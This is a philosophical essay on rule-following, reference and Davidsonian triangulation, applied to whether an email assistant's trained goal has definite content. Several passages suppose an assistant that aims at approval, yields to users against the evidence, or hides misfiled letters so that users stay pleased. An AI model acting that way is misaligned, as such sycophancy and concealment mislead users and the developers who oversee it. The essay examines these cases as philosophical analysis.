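According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John McDowell thinks the regress starts from a mistaken assumption, that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before anything can accord with it. In his view, people often understand a sign without interpreting it. The encyclopedia responds that even without that assumption, the question remains of what makes one way of applying a word correct and another incorrect.

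McDowell's point still helps with the inbox example. An observer has to interpret the assistant, but it doesn't follow that the assistant has to interpret the user's message by consulting a further rule. The message changes the network's activations, which produce its next action. The skeptic can still ask whether the action was correct, but the regress of rules doesn't show that the message had no effect until someone interpreted it.

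### Putnam's "just more theory"

Perhaps something other than words determines what words refer to. For example, "letter" might refer to letters because letters cause people to use the word. Hilary Putnam dismissed such proposals as "just more theory," arguing that the word "cause" is as open to reinterpretation as "letter."

Suppose the assistant accepts two true sentences, "The letter is at the top" and "The receipt is in the folder." Now let "letter" stand for the receipt and "receipt" for the letter. Let "at the top" apply to whatever is in the folder and "in the folder" to whatever is at the top. Both sentences are still true. Adding "Letters cause people to write 'letter'" doesn't rule out the swap, because "cause" can stand for whatever relation the receipt has to those uses of the word.

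Putnam's *Models and Reality* (1980) starts from a 1922 address by the logician Thoralf Skolem on the "relativity" of notions in set theory. But as Lewis (1984) points out in *Putnam's Paradox*, the argument requires only an elementary fact. Almost any world with enough things in it can make any consistent set of sentences true, if we may choose freely what the words stand for. If the only constraint on interpreting a speaker were to make everything they accept true, almost nobody could be wrong about anything. Their goals would also be indefinite, because interpretations that made all their beliefs true could still differ in what would satisfy those goals. Khlentzos (2025), in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, says Putnam's opponents must therefore explain what makes an interpretation the intended one, beyond meeting every observational and theoretical constraint anyone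 can think of.

Lewis thinks the conclusion is so incredible that a premise must be false. He begins with a case where description works. A detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, and the name gets its reference from words that already have theirs. Clarifications normally work the same way. The user explains "clear" using "overlook" and "reply," which succeeds if those words already have settled meanings. The problem arises only if every word is open to interpretation at once, because description then can't fully explain how any of them came to refer.

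Lewis replies to "just more theory" that a correct interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not merely make a statement of the constraint true. By analogy, an assistant could misread a note saying that its mailbox access is read-only, but if the access really is read-only, the assistant can't delete anything, however it reads the note. A challenger can still question the words of any stated constraint and never lose the debate, but as Lewis comments, "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another."

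This reply seems right to me, and it weakens the argument about answers considerably.

If something other than signs helps determine what a goal is about, the fact that each new sign can be reinterpreted doesn't show that the goal lacks definite content.

### Eligible properties and simplicity

Lewis also proposes that some things are more eligible to be referred to than others. Most collections of things are arbitrary, but a few reflect real similarities and differences in nature, and these are the more eligible referents. His example of a poor candidate is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, although people can refer to it, as he does in describing it. On his account, the correct interpretation best balances choosing eligible referents with making what people accept come out true.

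This counts against deviant readings such as quus. In a 1983 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis called quadding "worse by a disjunction" than adding, because its definition joins two procedures with an "or." "Quclear" has the same defect. Eligibility doesn't settle every choice between readings, though. Lewis grants that rabbit stages and attached rabbit parts are at most slightly less eligible than rabbits.

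Paul Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people know what they mean without working out which properties are most natural. This second objection has less force for AI systems, since we have no reason to assume that a system is an authority on its own goals. A more serious limitation is that the rival interpretation, on which the system aims at approval, isn't contrived. "What the user approves of" may be just as natural as "what the user wants," so the proposal gives little help in deciding which of the two is the system's goal, and that is the doubt that matters most in practice.

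Simplicity can do more than guide a guess about what someone meant only if it helps determine what they meant, which is a metaphysical claim similar to Lewis's. Addition is a simpler hypothesis than quus, and scientists prefer simpler hypotheses when the data fit several. But Kripke objected that simplicity can help people choose between hypotheses only if there is already a fact for them to be right or wrong about. His skeptic denies that any fact makes it true that someone meant addition, and preferring the simpler description does not establish such a fact. Lewis's proposal avoids this objection because he treats eligibility as part of what determines content, rather than as evidence about it.

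### Looking inside the system

Quine's linguist could use only what people did and what was happening around them, and Davidson set his interpreter a similar task. In 1974 Lewis allowed much more evidence. He imagined that we knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl and had to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Chalmers sides with Lewis and points out that this task is more realistic for AI systems, since developers have nearly complete access to a network's structure, weights and activations. He proposes "thought logging," which would produce a running list of a system's goals and judgments.

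One of Chalmers's examples is a network that other researchers trained to play the board game Othello. They found patterns of activity that matched the color of the tile on a given square. When they changed the pattern for a black tile into the one for a white tile, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. The pattern carried information about the board and also affected what the network did, and Chalmers thinks theories of content increasingly appeal to both roles.

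Such methods could provide evidence against quclear. An assistant that treats mailboxes with more than 200,000 messages differently needs a mechanism that responds to that number. If researchers found that a single mechanism handled mailboxes of every size, they could keep the deviant hypothesis only by counting part of the mechanism's normal operation as an error.

Kripke considered the suggestion that a person means addition because they contain a machine that adds. It did not satisfy him, because real machines are finite and can break down, and whether an output is a malfunction depends on what the machine was supposed to compute. Present methods also have practical limits. Chalmers notes that probes, which are classifiers trained to read a network's activity, work for belief-like states but don't obviously extend to goals. He adds that theories on which use determines content "often leave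 many indeterminacies."

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, makes this last point against interpretivism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires the best interpretation of it assigns. Several incompatible interpretations might fit an agent's behavior and internal organization equally well. A thought log would then depend partly on the interpreter's earlier choices, and there might be no unique list of goals to recover. The paper concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or justify strict constraints that leave only one interpretation.

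Chalmers could accept that conclusion, because his project does not depend on interpretivism. He also discusses theories on which content depends on what causes a state, or on what the state correlated with during evolution or learning. But he acknowledges that nobody has a complete theory of this kind. Internal evidence can eliminate candidates that behavior cannot, but whether only one remains depends on which theory of content is true.

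### Testing models on rules

In an October 2026 paper, Barman and colleagues compared training data to a person's past sums. They also tested whether language models can state a rule and apply it to new cases. One experiment used 214 pairs of math problems, with both problems in each pair sharing the same structure. For example, Janet's hens might lay 16 eggs, of which she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write a formula for her income, (a − b − c)d, and then apply that formula to a second problem, about a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks. The researchers compared how often the model succeeded this way with how often it solved the second problem directly.

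| Model | Solves the second problem directly | Solves it with its own formula | Solves it with its own formula, extended range of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The two models look equally good if we consider only direct answers. A model could also find the right formula and still use it incorrectly. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 problems, then solved 181 of the paired problems with the original numbers but only 90 with the extended range.

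In another experiment, the researchers gave the models a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B gave the right sum for 90 of 100 five-digit problems, but it carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. At 35 digits it gave the right sum for 39 of 100. Llama-3.1-70B gave the right sum for 82 of 100 problems at five digits and none at 35.

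These results matter for clarification because the models had been given the rule. A user who explains how to sort the mail and then sees it sorted correctly can't infer that the assistant is following the explanation.

Barman and colleagues also tried to improve addition by changing a network's inductive bias, its tendency to generalize from examples in some ways rather than others. They trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B to add numbers of up to 20 digits. Ordinary training gave 76% accuracy within that range and 0% at 23 and 24 digits. Adding position labels that helped the model line up the digits raised accuracy to 92% within the range and 34% at the longer lengths. The labels contained no instructions for adding or carrying, so the researchers credit most of the improvement at longer lengths to the change in bias.

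An inductive bias is a promising answer to the "just more theory" objection because it is a fact about the network, not another sentence for the network to interpret. It helps explain why a network extends a pattern in one way when its examples are consistent with many ways. Kripke's skeptic will reply that a bias determines what the network does next, but what it does could still be a mistake by the standard of its goal.

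These tests measure how reliably a model applies a rule. Failures don't support the skeptic, whose imagined person adds without error, and perfect scores wouldn't refute the skeptic. The tests are also a limited measure of reliability, because the researchers told the models which quantities to treat as variables, and some of the original problems may have been in the training data. The named models are also well behind the strongest current systems.

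### Certainty or the fact itself

Raising quclear's threshold after every test rules out only certainty. At each stage, there is a fact about whether the assistant would empty a slightly larger mailbox, and another test could reveal it. Formal learning theory describes a learner that can do well in this situation by assuming a general claim, such as that the assistant leaves the user's decisions at the top in mailboxes of every size, and giving it up if it meets a counterexample. This learner changes its mind at most once. Its present view can be correct even if it never knows that the view is final.

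Barman and colleagues object that the result assumes words keep the same meaning as the cases accumulate, which Kripke's skeptic disputes. The objection is fair, and it shows how the two kinds of doubt differ. Rival hypotheses give us reason to doubt that we know the goal, if the evidence has a settled meaning. But if every piece of evidence can be reinterpreted and nothing else constrains the choice, they give us reason to doubt that there is any fact about what the goal is.

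Quine's rabbit example casts doubt on whether there is a fact about which objects a word applies to, but it barely changes the conditions for satisfying a goal. The arguments of Kripke's skeptic and Putnam would remove facts about those conditions too, but for people as well as AI systems. The user's wish for a clear inbox would be as indefinite as the assistant's goal, and so would the skeptic's definition of "quclear." Kripke called his skeptic's conclusion "insane and intolerable." These arguments alone can't show that people have definite goals while AI systems don't. Anyone who believes this has to identify something that people have and the systems lack.

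The rival hypothesis, that the assistant aims at approval, doesn't depend on Kripke's skeptic being right. An assistant with that goal can understand every word the user writes, in the ordinary sense, and use that understanding to please them. Refuting the skeptic would therefore not reduce the doubt about which of the two goals training gave it. Even if training left that question unsettled, the assistant's other goals could still be definite.

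The argument's weakest premise is that an answer is only a sign to be interpreted. An answer also changes the assistant's activations, and its weights too if a developer trains on the conversation. If a goal's content depends partly on those activations or weights, an answer could help settle that content by changing them, even though the answer's text can still be read in deviant ways. That would be constitutive narrowing, provided the change didn't replace the goal with a different one.

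## Whether a question and its answer amount to triangulation

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that a creature that had never interacted with another would have no thoughts, so interaction does more than provide evidence of what a creature thinks. In the kind of interaction he meant, which he called triangulation, two creatures respond to the same thing in their surroundings and to each other's responses to it. If Davidson was right, and if a conversation with an assistant is triangulation, the conversation could help give the assistant's goal its content, which would be constitutive narrowing.

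### Distance and aspect

Davidson held that the content of a person's simplest thoughts depends on what typically causes them. Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson’s Semantic Externalism*, quotes him applying this to the first sentences people learn, such as "Doggie," "Fire" and Quine's "Gavagai." On this account, a child's thought that there is a cow is about cows because cows have usually caused such thoughts.

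But the cow is only one link in a chain of causes. The chain reaches back to whatever led to there being cows, and forward to the light that travels from the cow to the child's eyes and the nerves it stimulates. All of these causes are involved whenever the child sees a cow, so something has to explain why the child's thought is about the cow and not about the light or the nerves. This is the distance problem. There is also an aspect problem, because even a thought about the cow could be about it as an animal, as a large brown thing or as something that lives in a field.

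Trained goals raise similar problems, although this comparison goes beyond Davidson's own examples. How the email assistant handles a letter affects whether the user is pleased, which affects the rating and, if the developer trains on it, the weights. The problem of distance is that the assistant's standing goal could be about the letters, the user's approval or the rating itself. The problem of aspect arises if every letter that belonged at the top in training was both one the user needed to answer and one the user was glad to see there, since the goal could then be about either feature.

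Davidson introduced triangulation in 1982 as an analogy. Someone bolted to the earth can tell an object's direction but not its distance, while someone who can move can work out the distance by looking from two places. Davidson thought another speaker likewise provides a second point of view on the world. James, in *Triangulating Triangulation*, quotes a later example in which two individuals hide behind trees whenever they see a lion, and each learns to hide when the other does. One day both see the same lion, but in poor light one reacts as if it were a gazelle. Their responses no longer match, and one of them has made a mistake. Davidson claimed only that the idea of error could arise in such conditions, since two creatures could go through all this without having the idea.

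### Verheggen's reconstruction

Davidson never set out the argument in full in one place. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, reconstructs it in thirteen steps, which come to roughly this:

1. What typically causes a basic thought helps determine its content.
2. These causes are ambiguous in both distance and aspect.
3. For a creature that has always been alone, which Verheggen calls a solitaire, no fact singles out one cause. The trouble isn't just that an observer couldn't find it.
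4. Two creatures without language can respond to the same thing and to each other. This is primitive triangulation, and it makes it possible to say that they are responding to something beyond their own skin.
5. Primitive triangulation doesn't solve the aspect problem, because any set of causes has endlessly many properties in common. The thinker herself has to treat some causes as similar and others as different.
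6. To do this, she must be able to distinguish causes that are similar from causes that only seem so to her. She therefore needs a concept of objectivity.
7. People who talk to each other can disagree about their surroundings and settle the matter in a way that doesn't depend on either one's mere say. This is linguistic triangulation, and it puts them in a position to have the concept.
8. A solitaire can't do this, because she always has the only say.
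9. So both thought and language require a history of linguistic triangulation.

Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, quotes an example from a book that Verheggen wrote with Robert Myers. Two people who have been picking blackberries from a bush come to a bush with no berries. One insists that it is the same bush, now empty, and the other that they took a wrong turn. They have to work out together who is right. A solitaire might also be surprised to find no berries, but Verheggen argues that whichever conclusion the solitaire drew would be correct according to her.

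On this account, two people can together fix what they mean, without the wider community that Kripke's solution requires. Facts also can't determine what a speaker means if she has no beliefs about them. Since Oscar knows no chemistry, the difference between H2O and XYZ couldn't by itself give him a new concept when he moves to Twin Earth.

Speakers don't need to triangulate on everything they talk about. According to Verheggen, someone could mean table by "table" without ever having triangulated on tables, as long as triangulation had fixed the meanings of some of her other words. Once a word has a meaning, her judgments about what she means by it track that meaning rather than create it. Most questions and answers between people therefore leave contents unchanged. When a waiter asks whether a customer wants still or sparkling water, both already know what the words mean, and the waiter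 learns only which one the customer wants. A clarifying question could help fix the content of an assistant's goal only if some of that content was still open when the assistant asked.

### Whether a second speaker helps

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, doubts that adding a second creature removes the ambiguity. Suppose two people watching the news on television make the same exclamation. The screen caused both responses, but so did the light in front of it, the signal that reached the set, the television studio and the events in the report. Davidson suggested choosing the nearest cause they share, but that would be the light, which isn't what the viewers are thinking about. Observing them for longer doesn't help, because similar chains of causes lead up to their responses every night. The problem also arises without television, though it is easier to see there, because any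 event depends on many earlier ones and so two responses that share one cause also share many others.

An interpreter must also decide which causes and which responses count as similar. Davidson appealed to the fact that people effortlessly group sightings of cows together. James considers shared, inborn standards of similarity fundamental to triangulation and thinks many critics are baffled because they leave them out. Ludwig objects that Davidson's appeal to similarity abandons his aim of grounding content in publicly observable facts that don't already involve minds, because what strikes us as similar is a fact about our own psychology. The appeal also assumes that the creature we are interpreting finds the same things similar. We have good evidence of this for other people, but no reason to expect it of every possible thinker.

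Ludwig thinks a person could come to understand error on their own. Someone sees what looks like a man on a hillside, walks closer, and two minutes later sees a small, withered tree in the same spot. Since men don't turn into trees, the person can conclude that the earlier belief was false without asking anyone. He adds that having a concept depends on what someone can do with it now, not on how they acquired it. Even if people used the concept of error only in conversation, someone who was able to converse but had never done so might still have the concept.

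His most direct argument concerns two imaginary castaways. On a desert island, sand, seawater and coconuts turn by chance into an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate, Robin, has never met anyone, but she builds a shelter, gathers berries and would greet a visitor in what sounds like fluent English. The ordinary interpretation, that she speaks English, fits everything she does or would do. Suppose, as Davidson's argument requires, that Robin's behavior isn't enough to give her definite thoughts, because some radically different interpretation fits it just as well.

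Now suppose that Friday, a duplicate of the original person's best friend, appears on the other side of the island. A deviant interpretation should fit Friday considered on his own, just as one fits Robin. The two then meet, become inseparable, and argue about whether they have visited a certain blackberry bush before. The ordinary interpretations of Robin and Friday fit together when they talk, and Ludwig sees no reason why the deviant ones shouldn't too. If they do, a deviant interpretation also fits the pair, and Friday's arrival doesn't help decide which interpretation is correct. Similarly, an observer who reads "clear" as "quclear" for both the user and the assistant will find that they agree throughout a conversation about a small mailbox.

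Ludwig also questions the assumption that something must determine what thoughts are about. The alternative is that what a thought is about is a basic fact that nothing else explains. He finds Davidson's case for the assumption circular, because it relies on the claim that thought requires language, and the triangulation argument for that claim in turn relies on the same assumption.

Verheggen replies that Ludwig uses the wrong test. He describes the pair's behavior from outside, in terms that leave open whether they have thoughts, and asks what it has that Robin's lacked. Verheggen thinks we can't identify content from behavior described this way. We can only explain it "from within," by considering what people do when they talk to each other. On her approach, we first suppose that a solitaire has thoughts and ask how she could objectively settle a disagreement with herself. She couldn't,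 so we conclude that she had no thoughts. If we suppose that two speakers have thoughts, we can make sense of how they would settle a dispute, so the problem doesn't arise.

Verheggen also accuses Ludwig of begging the question by imagining a Robin who produces English-sounding sentences without explaining how Robin could have come to have a language. An observer who couldn't interact with Robin and Friday couldn't interpret them either. As for the assumption that something determines content, she thinks philosophers shouldn't give up too soon on explaining what it is for thoughts to have the contents they do.

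Her reply explains the form of the argument, but it doesn't show that a solitaire always has the only say. A solitaire who keeps returning to an empty bush will go hungry, whatever she decides about it. Two people who agree that they took a wrong turn can also both be mistaken. If they are, it is because of the facts about the bush, and such facts can make a solitaire mistaken too. The blackberry example supports a weaker conclusion, that arguing with other people is one good way to learn the difference between what is so and what seems so.

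The reply also limits what anyone could conclude about an AI system. Verheggen offers necessary conditions for meaning something by a word and thinks no one can give sufficient ones without using notions such as meaning. So an assistant could satisfy every condition she states and still mean nothing. If she is right that content is visible only to participants, a tester couldn't discover it by reading transcripts. Ludwig's argument is also limited, because he describes Robin only by her actual and potential behavior, whereas researchers can also examine an assistant's internal states, which might exclude some deviant interpretations.

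### From thoughts to goals

Goals are more like desires than beliefs, and triangulation less clearly applies to desires. Davidson thought it did, arguing in passages that Ludwig quotes that interpreters identify what other people value by finding objects that cause similar attitudes in both parties, and so must find that they share many values with those people.

Ludwig objects that beliefs are supposed to match the world, whereas desires are supposed to get the world to match them. An interpreter can connect the sentence "The moon is full" with full moons, but a person can want an end to poverty without ever having seen one. Interpreters therefore identify desires indirectly, by asking which ones would make sense of a person's actions, given the person's beliefs. This doesn't obviously require any agreement about values.

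Myers (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley*, begins his defense of the extension with beliefs about reasons, such as the belief that a skill is worth developing. On his reading of Davidson, these beliefs get their contents when people respond together to properties that are both evaluative and causal. He holds that the contents of desires ultimately depend on triangulation too, because desires, taken as a whole, aim to get matters of value right.

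Myers's example is a chess player who wants to win but isn't even slightly disposed to do so by unnerving her opponents. She wants to win because playing well develops a skill she thinks worth having, and unnerving people wouldn't develop it. He takes this to show that desires respond to judgments about reasons. Ludwig thinks ordinary decision theory, in which desires simply have different strengths, can explain the case. A rational player chooses the action with the highest expected value:

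expected value of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × value of the outcome

To use invented numbers, suppose winning is worth 2 to her and improving her game is worth 5. Fair play gives her a 50% chance of winning and a 90% chance of improving, for a value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Unnerving her opponent gives her an 80% chance of winning but only a 10% chance of improving, for a value of 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.1. So she plays fairly, and the calculation uses only her desires and her beliefs about what will happen. Myers replies that the same question arises about her desire to improve, which also wouldn't dispose her to use just any method that worked. Hurley (2020), in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe*, agrees with him that triangulation extends to desires, but holds that judgments of value are part of what desires are.

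Myers insists that triangulation requires a third point, something both parties are trying to get right. He contrasts it with Gilbert Harman's idea that people fix some of their attitudes through implicit bargaining. Such bargaining is not triangulation because, although bargainers respond to each other, there is no independent truth about their circumstances for them to discover.

The contrast suggests a difficulty for conversations about an assistant's goal, though Myers doesn't discuss them. When the user says where letters should go, there is a third point only if something could make the user wrong. For Myers, this might be a real value, such as the value of keeping one's home. A less controversial candidate is what the user actually wants, which people can misjudge. Someone may ask for an empty list and realize only after losing a lease that they never wanted this. But if the user has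 no settled wish and just decides, the answer can't be mistaken, and the exchange is closer to giving an order than to triangulating.

### Three exchanges with an assistant

Verheggen's conditions suggest three questions to ask about an exchange:

- **Shared cause:** Are both parties responding to the same thing, apart from each other's words?
- **Mutual response:** Does each respond to the other's response to that thing?
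- **Grasp of error:** Can each recognize that it might be wrong, in a dispute that neither can settle by mere say?

She stated her conditions for people. The checklist and the table's verdicts extend her account to AI systems, and she might not accept them.

| Exchange | Shared cause | Mutual response | Grasp of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks in text how to treat a kind of letter | None beyond the words | Only to each other's words | Not tested |
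| The assistant and the user inspect the same lease | The file | Possible, but not guaranteed | Not tested unless they disagree |
| They disagree about a date in the lease, and either could be wrong | The file | Yes, if each takes account of the other's reading | Some evidence, if the lease decides who gives way |

In the first exchange, the assistant asks before the flight whether to leave at the top any letters that only the user can decide on, and the user says yes. No such letter has arrived yet. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that exchanges like this are real conversations, even though the parties are not equals, because each contribution responds to earlier ones and can redirect the discussion. That seems right, but a real conversation can still lack the third point that triangulation requires, a shared cause. The user and the assistant have both encountered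 letters before, and those letters are arguably the shared cause, but only the word "letter" connects them to this exchange, and triangulation was supposed to explain how such words get their meaning.

The second exchange begins when the lease arrives as an attachment. The assistant receives it as tokens, and the user sees shapes on a screen. Neither has the other's input, so the file is a better candidate for what they are both discussing than anything on one side alone. Triangulation helps somewhat with the distance problem here, since it gives a reason to take the assistant's remarks to be about the file and not about its own tokens. But it doesn't exclude more distant causes of both responses, such as the landlord who wrote the lease or the template the landlord copied, just as it didn't exclude the studio for the television viewers.

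A user and an assistant can have access to the same file without responding to each other. *AI in society* (2022), which had already applied triangulation to human-machine teams, notes that a machine may respond to a person or to an object without responding to the object in light of the person's response. Suppose the user highlights one clause of the lease and asks, "Is this normal?" An assistant that examines the clause and considers what might have worried the user comes closer to triangulating than one that ignores what the user noticed and summarizes the whole document.

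*AI in society* uses "convergent cause" for the complete pattern, in which the machine responds to the person as the person responds to the object, and the person notices this and acts accordingly. The pattern comes in degrees, and a machine in a team falls somewhere between a solitaire and an agent. The paper partly measures convergence by how readily people attribute intentions to the machine. That could help predict how people will behave, but people also say that a robot vacuum is looking for dirt, which doesn't show that the vacuum can tell when it has made a mistake.

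Some evidence suggests that shared access helps people and AI systems coordinate. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people and an AI model solved puzzles together, taking the roles of helper and worker. They described the pieces differently but moved toward a shared way of referring to them. When the model was the worker and both could see the same view, it asked for fewer clarifications over successive puzzles. This is encouraging, given Ludwig's point that different kinds of thinkers may find different things similar. But the two could agree on which piece to move without settling whether the model's words were about the piece, its shape or its place in the picture, so the aspect problem remains.

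The third exchange adds a dispute over the lease's renewal deadline, written as 7/6, which the assistant reads as June 7 and the user as July 6. They look for another date and find that the tenancy began on 31/8, which makes sense only if the day comes first. That date, rather than either party's word, shows that the user was wrong, and a start date of 8/31 would have shown that the assistant was.

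This exchange resembles the argument over the blackberry bush more than the other two do. If the assistant changes its reading when the lease contradicts it and otherwise keeps it, it appears to distinguish between how things are and how they seemed to it. One such dispute is weak evidence, because a simple program for checking date formats could behave the same way. Verheggen requires a history of many interactions with other speakers and with the world. An assistant that did as well in disputes about rent, repairs and who had moved a letter would be much harder to explain by a few fixed rules.

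### An assistant that always yields

Suppose the assistant apologizes and accepts July 6 because the user insists on it, regardless of what the lease says. If it does this in every dispute, the user is in the position of Verheggen's solitaire, because the user alone decides what is correct and the assistant adds no second point of view that could show the user to be wrong. An assistant that never yields has the opposite fault, since it alone settles every dispute.

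The user can't make up for this by keeping track of correct and incorrect uses on the assistant's behalf. Verheggen considered whether someone without a concept of objectivity could have a language because another person, who had the concept, fixed the meanings of her words. She rejected the idea because the speaker has to distinguish correct from incorrect uses herself, or we couldn't really tell her from an automaton.

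An assistant that yields in words may still disagree. If it says "July 6" and then sets a reminder for June 7, its conduct still fits its original reading. An assistant can also do what the user asks while disagreeing about the facts, as in "I've put July 6 in your calendar, as you asked, but the lease says June 7." So an assistant that accepts correction and obeys its user can still disagree in the way Verheggen requires. But training on ratings could remove this ability if users rate the assistant lower for contradicting them.

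Facts and instructions are harder to tell apart when the assistant and the user disagree about what the user wants. An assistant might say, "You asked for an empty list, but you were upset the last time I filed a letter like this." This is a real disagreement if the user's past reactions count as evidence of what the user wants. If the user's latest statement settles the question by definition, the assistant has nothing to be right or wrong about, and it makes no difference whether the assistant yields.

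### Whether the assistant's words mean anything

These verdicts all assume that the assistant can take part in a disagreement. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a speaker's words have meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack them. In their example, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She believes it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is sports equipment. Most people would judge that she has said something false, so her intention must help determine what her sentence means. They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, because any string of sounds or letters could have meant something else.

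Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only modest intentions. A speaker needs concepts that correspond to her words and help explain what she says, but she doesn't need to think about the conventions of English or be able to describe what she is doing. They think language models lack even these concepts. The models break text into tokens that often don't match meaningful units, and assign "bat" the same vector, or list of numbers, whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. Training teaches the models to predict tokens, so if they intend anything, they intend to predict the next one.

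Other philosophers have argued that such intentions are unnecessary. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen point out that someone who learns the name "Peano" from an unreliable web page can use it to refer to Peano, even if everything they believe about him is false. A model might likewise acquire the meanings of words from the text of a community that already uses them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a system's name refers to the main causal source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for "Muhammad," a name that millions of people share. On Cappelen and Dever's proposal, if most of the information the model associates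 with the name came from a famous boxer, the name would refer to the boxer even when the model was telling another Muhammad his credit score.

They say chatbots are useful because people lend the outputs an "ersatz meaning." If an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like Sita's sentence, a passerby would naturally read it as English and think of one kind of bat or the other. On this view, the assistant's question about letters means something only because the user treats it as if a competent speaker had asked it. The user's answer could still change what the assistant does, but the two would not have agreed or disagreed about anything.

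The argument about vectors is weaker than it looks. A model begins with the same vector for each occurrence of a token, but its later layers change the vector according to the surrounding text, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The claim that models learn only from text doesn't apply to those also trained on images. Training a model to predict tokens doesn't determine what it represents in order to predict them. For example, the network trained on Othello moves came to track the state of the board. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also note that vectors have infinitely many possible interpretations, but so do patterns of brain activity.

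They say that implicit intentions amount to connections between internal representations and behavior, which suggests a test. If researchers found a state in the assistant that represented the deadline in the lease and led it to write "June 7," that state would be a candidate for the kind of intention they say is missing. They could still deny that the state represented the deadline, but they would need an argument that didn't rely on tokenization.

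A follower of Davidson would object that Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain things in the wrong order. They use intentions to explain how words get their meanings, but Davidson thought that nobody could have an intention with definite content without having taken part in linguistic communication. He would therefore ask whether the assistant had a history of talking with others about a shared world, not whether it had the right intentions before the conversation began. A model's training text contains many such conversations between other people, but the model took no part in them.

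Even if the assistant does triangulate with its user, this does not rule out the rival interpretation that its goal is approval. The argument over the date might help make the assistant's thoughts about deadlines definite without affecting which standing goal those thoughts serve.

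## Correction, community and learning history as what fixes content

Davidson held that two speakers who argue about a shared world help give each other's words their content. Other philosophers give interaction a different role. Kripke's own solution to the quus puzzle relies on what a community accepts, Philip Pettit's *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following* relies on how people treat disagreement, and functional theories rely on the selection or feedback that shaped a creature's behavior. These three accounts lead to different conclusions about what a user's correction does to the email assistant's goal.

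### Kripke's skeptical solution

A straight solution to the quus puzzle would find a fact that makes it true that someone means addition. Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, offers a skeptical solution instead. He concedes that there is no such fact, but denies that talk of meaning is therefore empty. People can still ask when they are entitled to say that Jones means addition, and what they gain by saying it.

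Other speakers are entitled to say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple problems. His wrong answers have to look like mistakes in following a procedure they share, such as forgetting to carry. Answering 5 to 68 + 57 doesn't look like that kind of mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the benefit of making such judgments with someone who wants to buy five apples and needs to know which grocers count as they do.

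On this view, people who say that the assistant understands "clear" are accepting it as one of those who can be trusted to sort the mail. A correction may lead the assistant to sort as they would, and so entitle them to say that it understands. But the correction neither reveals a fact about the assistant's goal nor creates one, so the difference between evidential and constitutive narrowing disappears. The condition about procedure also makes acceptance harder to earn than it sounds. One model that Barman and colleagues tested often reached the right sum through wrong steps, and someone who read those steps might refuse to say that it meant addition.

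One objection is that a whole community can be wrong. If everyone forgot to carry, 19 + 19 would still be 38. Kripke can agree, because he doesn't define the sum as the answer most people give. That definition would supply the kind of fact his skeptic denies. He describes only when people count each other as competent, and we would not say that people who all forgot to carry were adding well. This reply is less satisfying from inside the imagined community, where everyone agrees and so has no grounds for calling anyone mistaken. Kripke thinks there is no further fact about what they mean that they have missed.

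Assistants could produce a community like this. If every user is pleased with an assistant that hides its mistakes, they will all say that it does what they want. The misfiled letters are still in the folder, and a developer who found them could dispute that claim, but until someone looks, nobody has a reason to withdraw it.

Critics also argue that the skeptical solution is incoherent. If "Jones means addition" doesn't state a fact, it must do some other job, with proper and improper uses. "Let's write a fugue!" doesn't state a fact either, but it is proper only if the speaker plans to write one. A skeptic can suggest that from next year it will be proper only if the speaker plans to write a novel. Ruling this out seems to require a fact about how to use the words, but defenders of the skeptical solution accept that there are no such facts. Allan Gibbard, whose own theory of meaning faces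 a similar charge, replies with a comparison to ethics. A hedonist can hold that being good consists in being pleasurable, which is a natural property, even though that claim is a moral one. Likewise, meaning might consist in natural facts, even though the claim that it does isn't purely factual.

George Wilson draws a milder lesson from Kripke's puzzle, that there are facts about meaning but what people mean "gets settled only over the course of time." If so, later corrections could help settle it, much as Jackman thinks later use can. Critics object that Wilson's view threatens to make meaning subjective, or that the original puzzle arises again for his facts.

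### Pettit's shared targets

Pettit wants to show that people really do follow rules, including rules for words they can't define. He imagines "humanoids," creatures like us who don't yet follow rules, and asks which ordinary practices would lead them to start.

Pettit calls the starting point sensitization. A pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors will peck at new ones, whatever their color. Pettit grants that the pigeon believes a door is triangular. But it has no thoughts about triangularity itself, so it can't try to identify triangles correctly.

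Joint action makes the humanoids think about kinds as well as things. Those who hunt together have to share an idea of what they are hunting, just as small children who build a tower together share an idea of the game and protest when a partner stops. The hunters may invent a word for their prey, such as "tigroo," but for each hunter a tigroo is still whatever that hunter feels inclined to call one. If one calls an animal a tigroo and another doesn't, they can give up the hunt, and neither has reason to think that anyone made a mistake.

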